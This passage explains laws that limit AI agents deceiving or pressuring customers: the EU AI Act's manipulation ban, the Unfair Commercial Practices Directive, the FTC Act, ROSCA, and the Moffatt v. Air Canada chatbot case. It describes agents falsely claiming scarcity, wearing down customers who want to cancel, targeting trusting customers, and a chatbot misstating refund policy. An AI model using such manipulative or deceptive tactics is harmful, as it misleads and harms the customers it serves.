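Some steering is illegal whatever the contract rewards. Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that do this by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban can cover techniques that a system learned in training without anyone intending it. Most needless upgrades and delayed refunds probably don't cause enough harm to fall under the ban.

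The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no such requirement. It forbids misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive practices that are likely to change a consumer's decision. Those decisions include whether to keep a product or exercise a right under a contract, so the directive covers support conversations as well as sales. Falsely telling a customer that only two items are left is a misleading statement about availability. Wearing down a gym member who wants to cancel may be an aggressive practice, since the directive mentions onerous barriers to ending a contract.

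In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. The commission considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision, and the commission doesn't have to prove intent. If a practice targets a particular group, the commission considers its effect on a reasonable member of that group. A company whose agent misleads only trusting customers therefore couldn't defend itself by arguing that most people would not have been misled. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act also requires companies that sell subscriptions online to provide a simple way to stop the charges.

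A deployer may also have to honour what its agent says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and few customers will sue over that amount. A deployer can still use the risk to negotiate a contract that requires the vendor to cover refunds and damages resulting from the agent's false statements.
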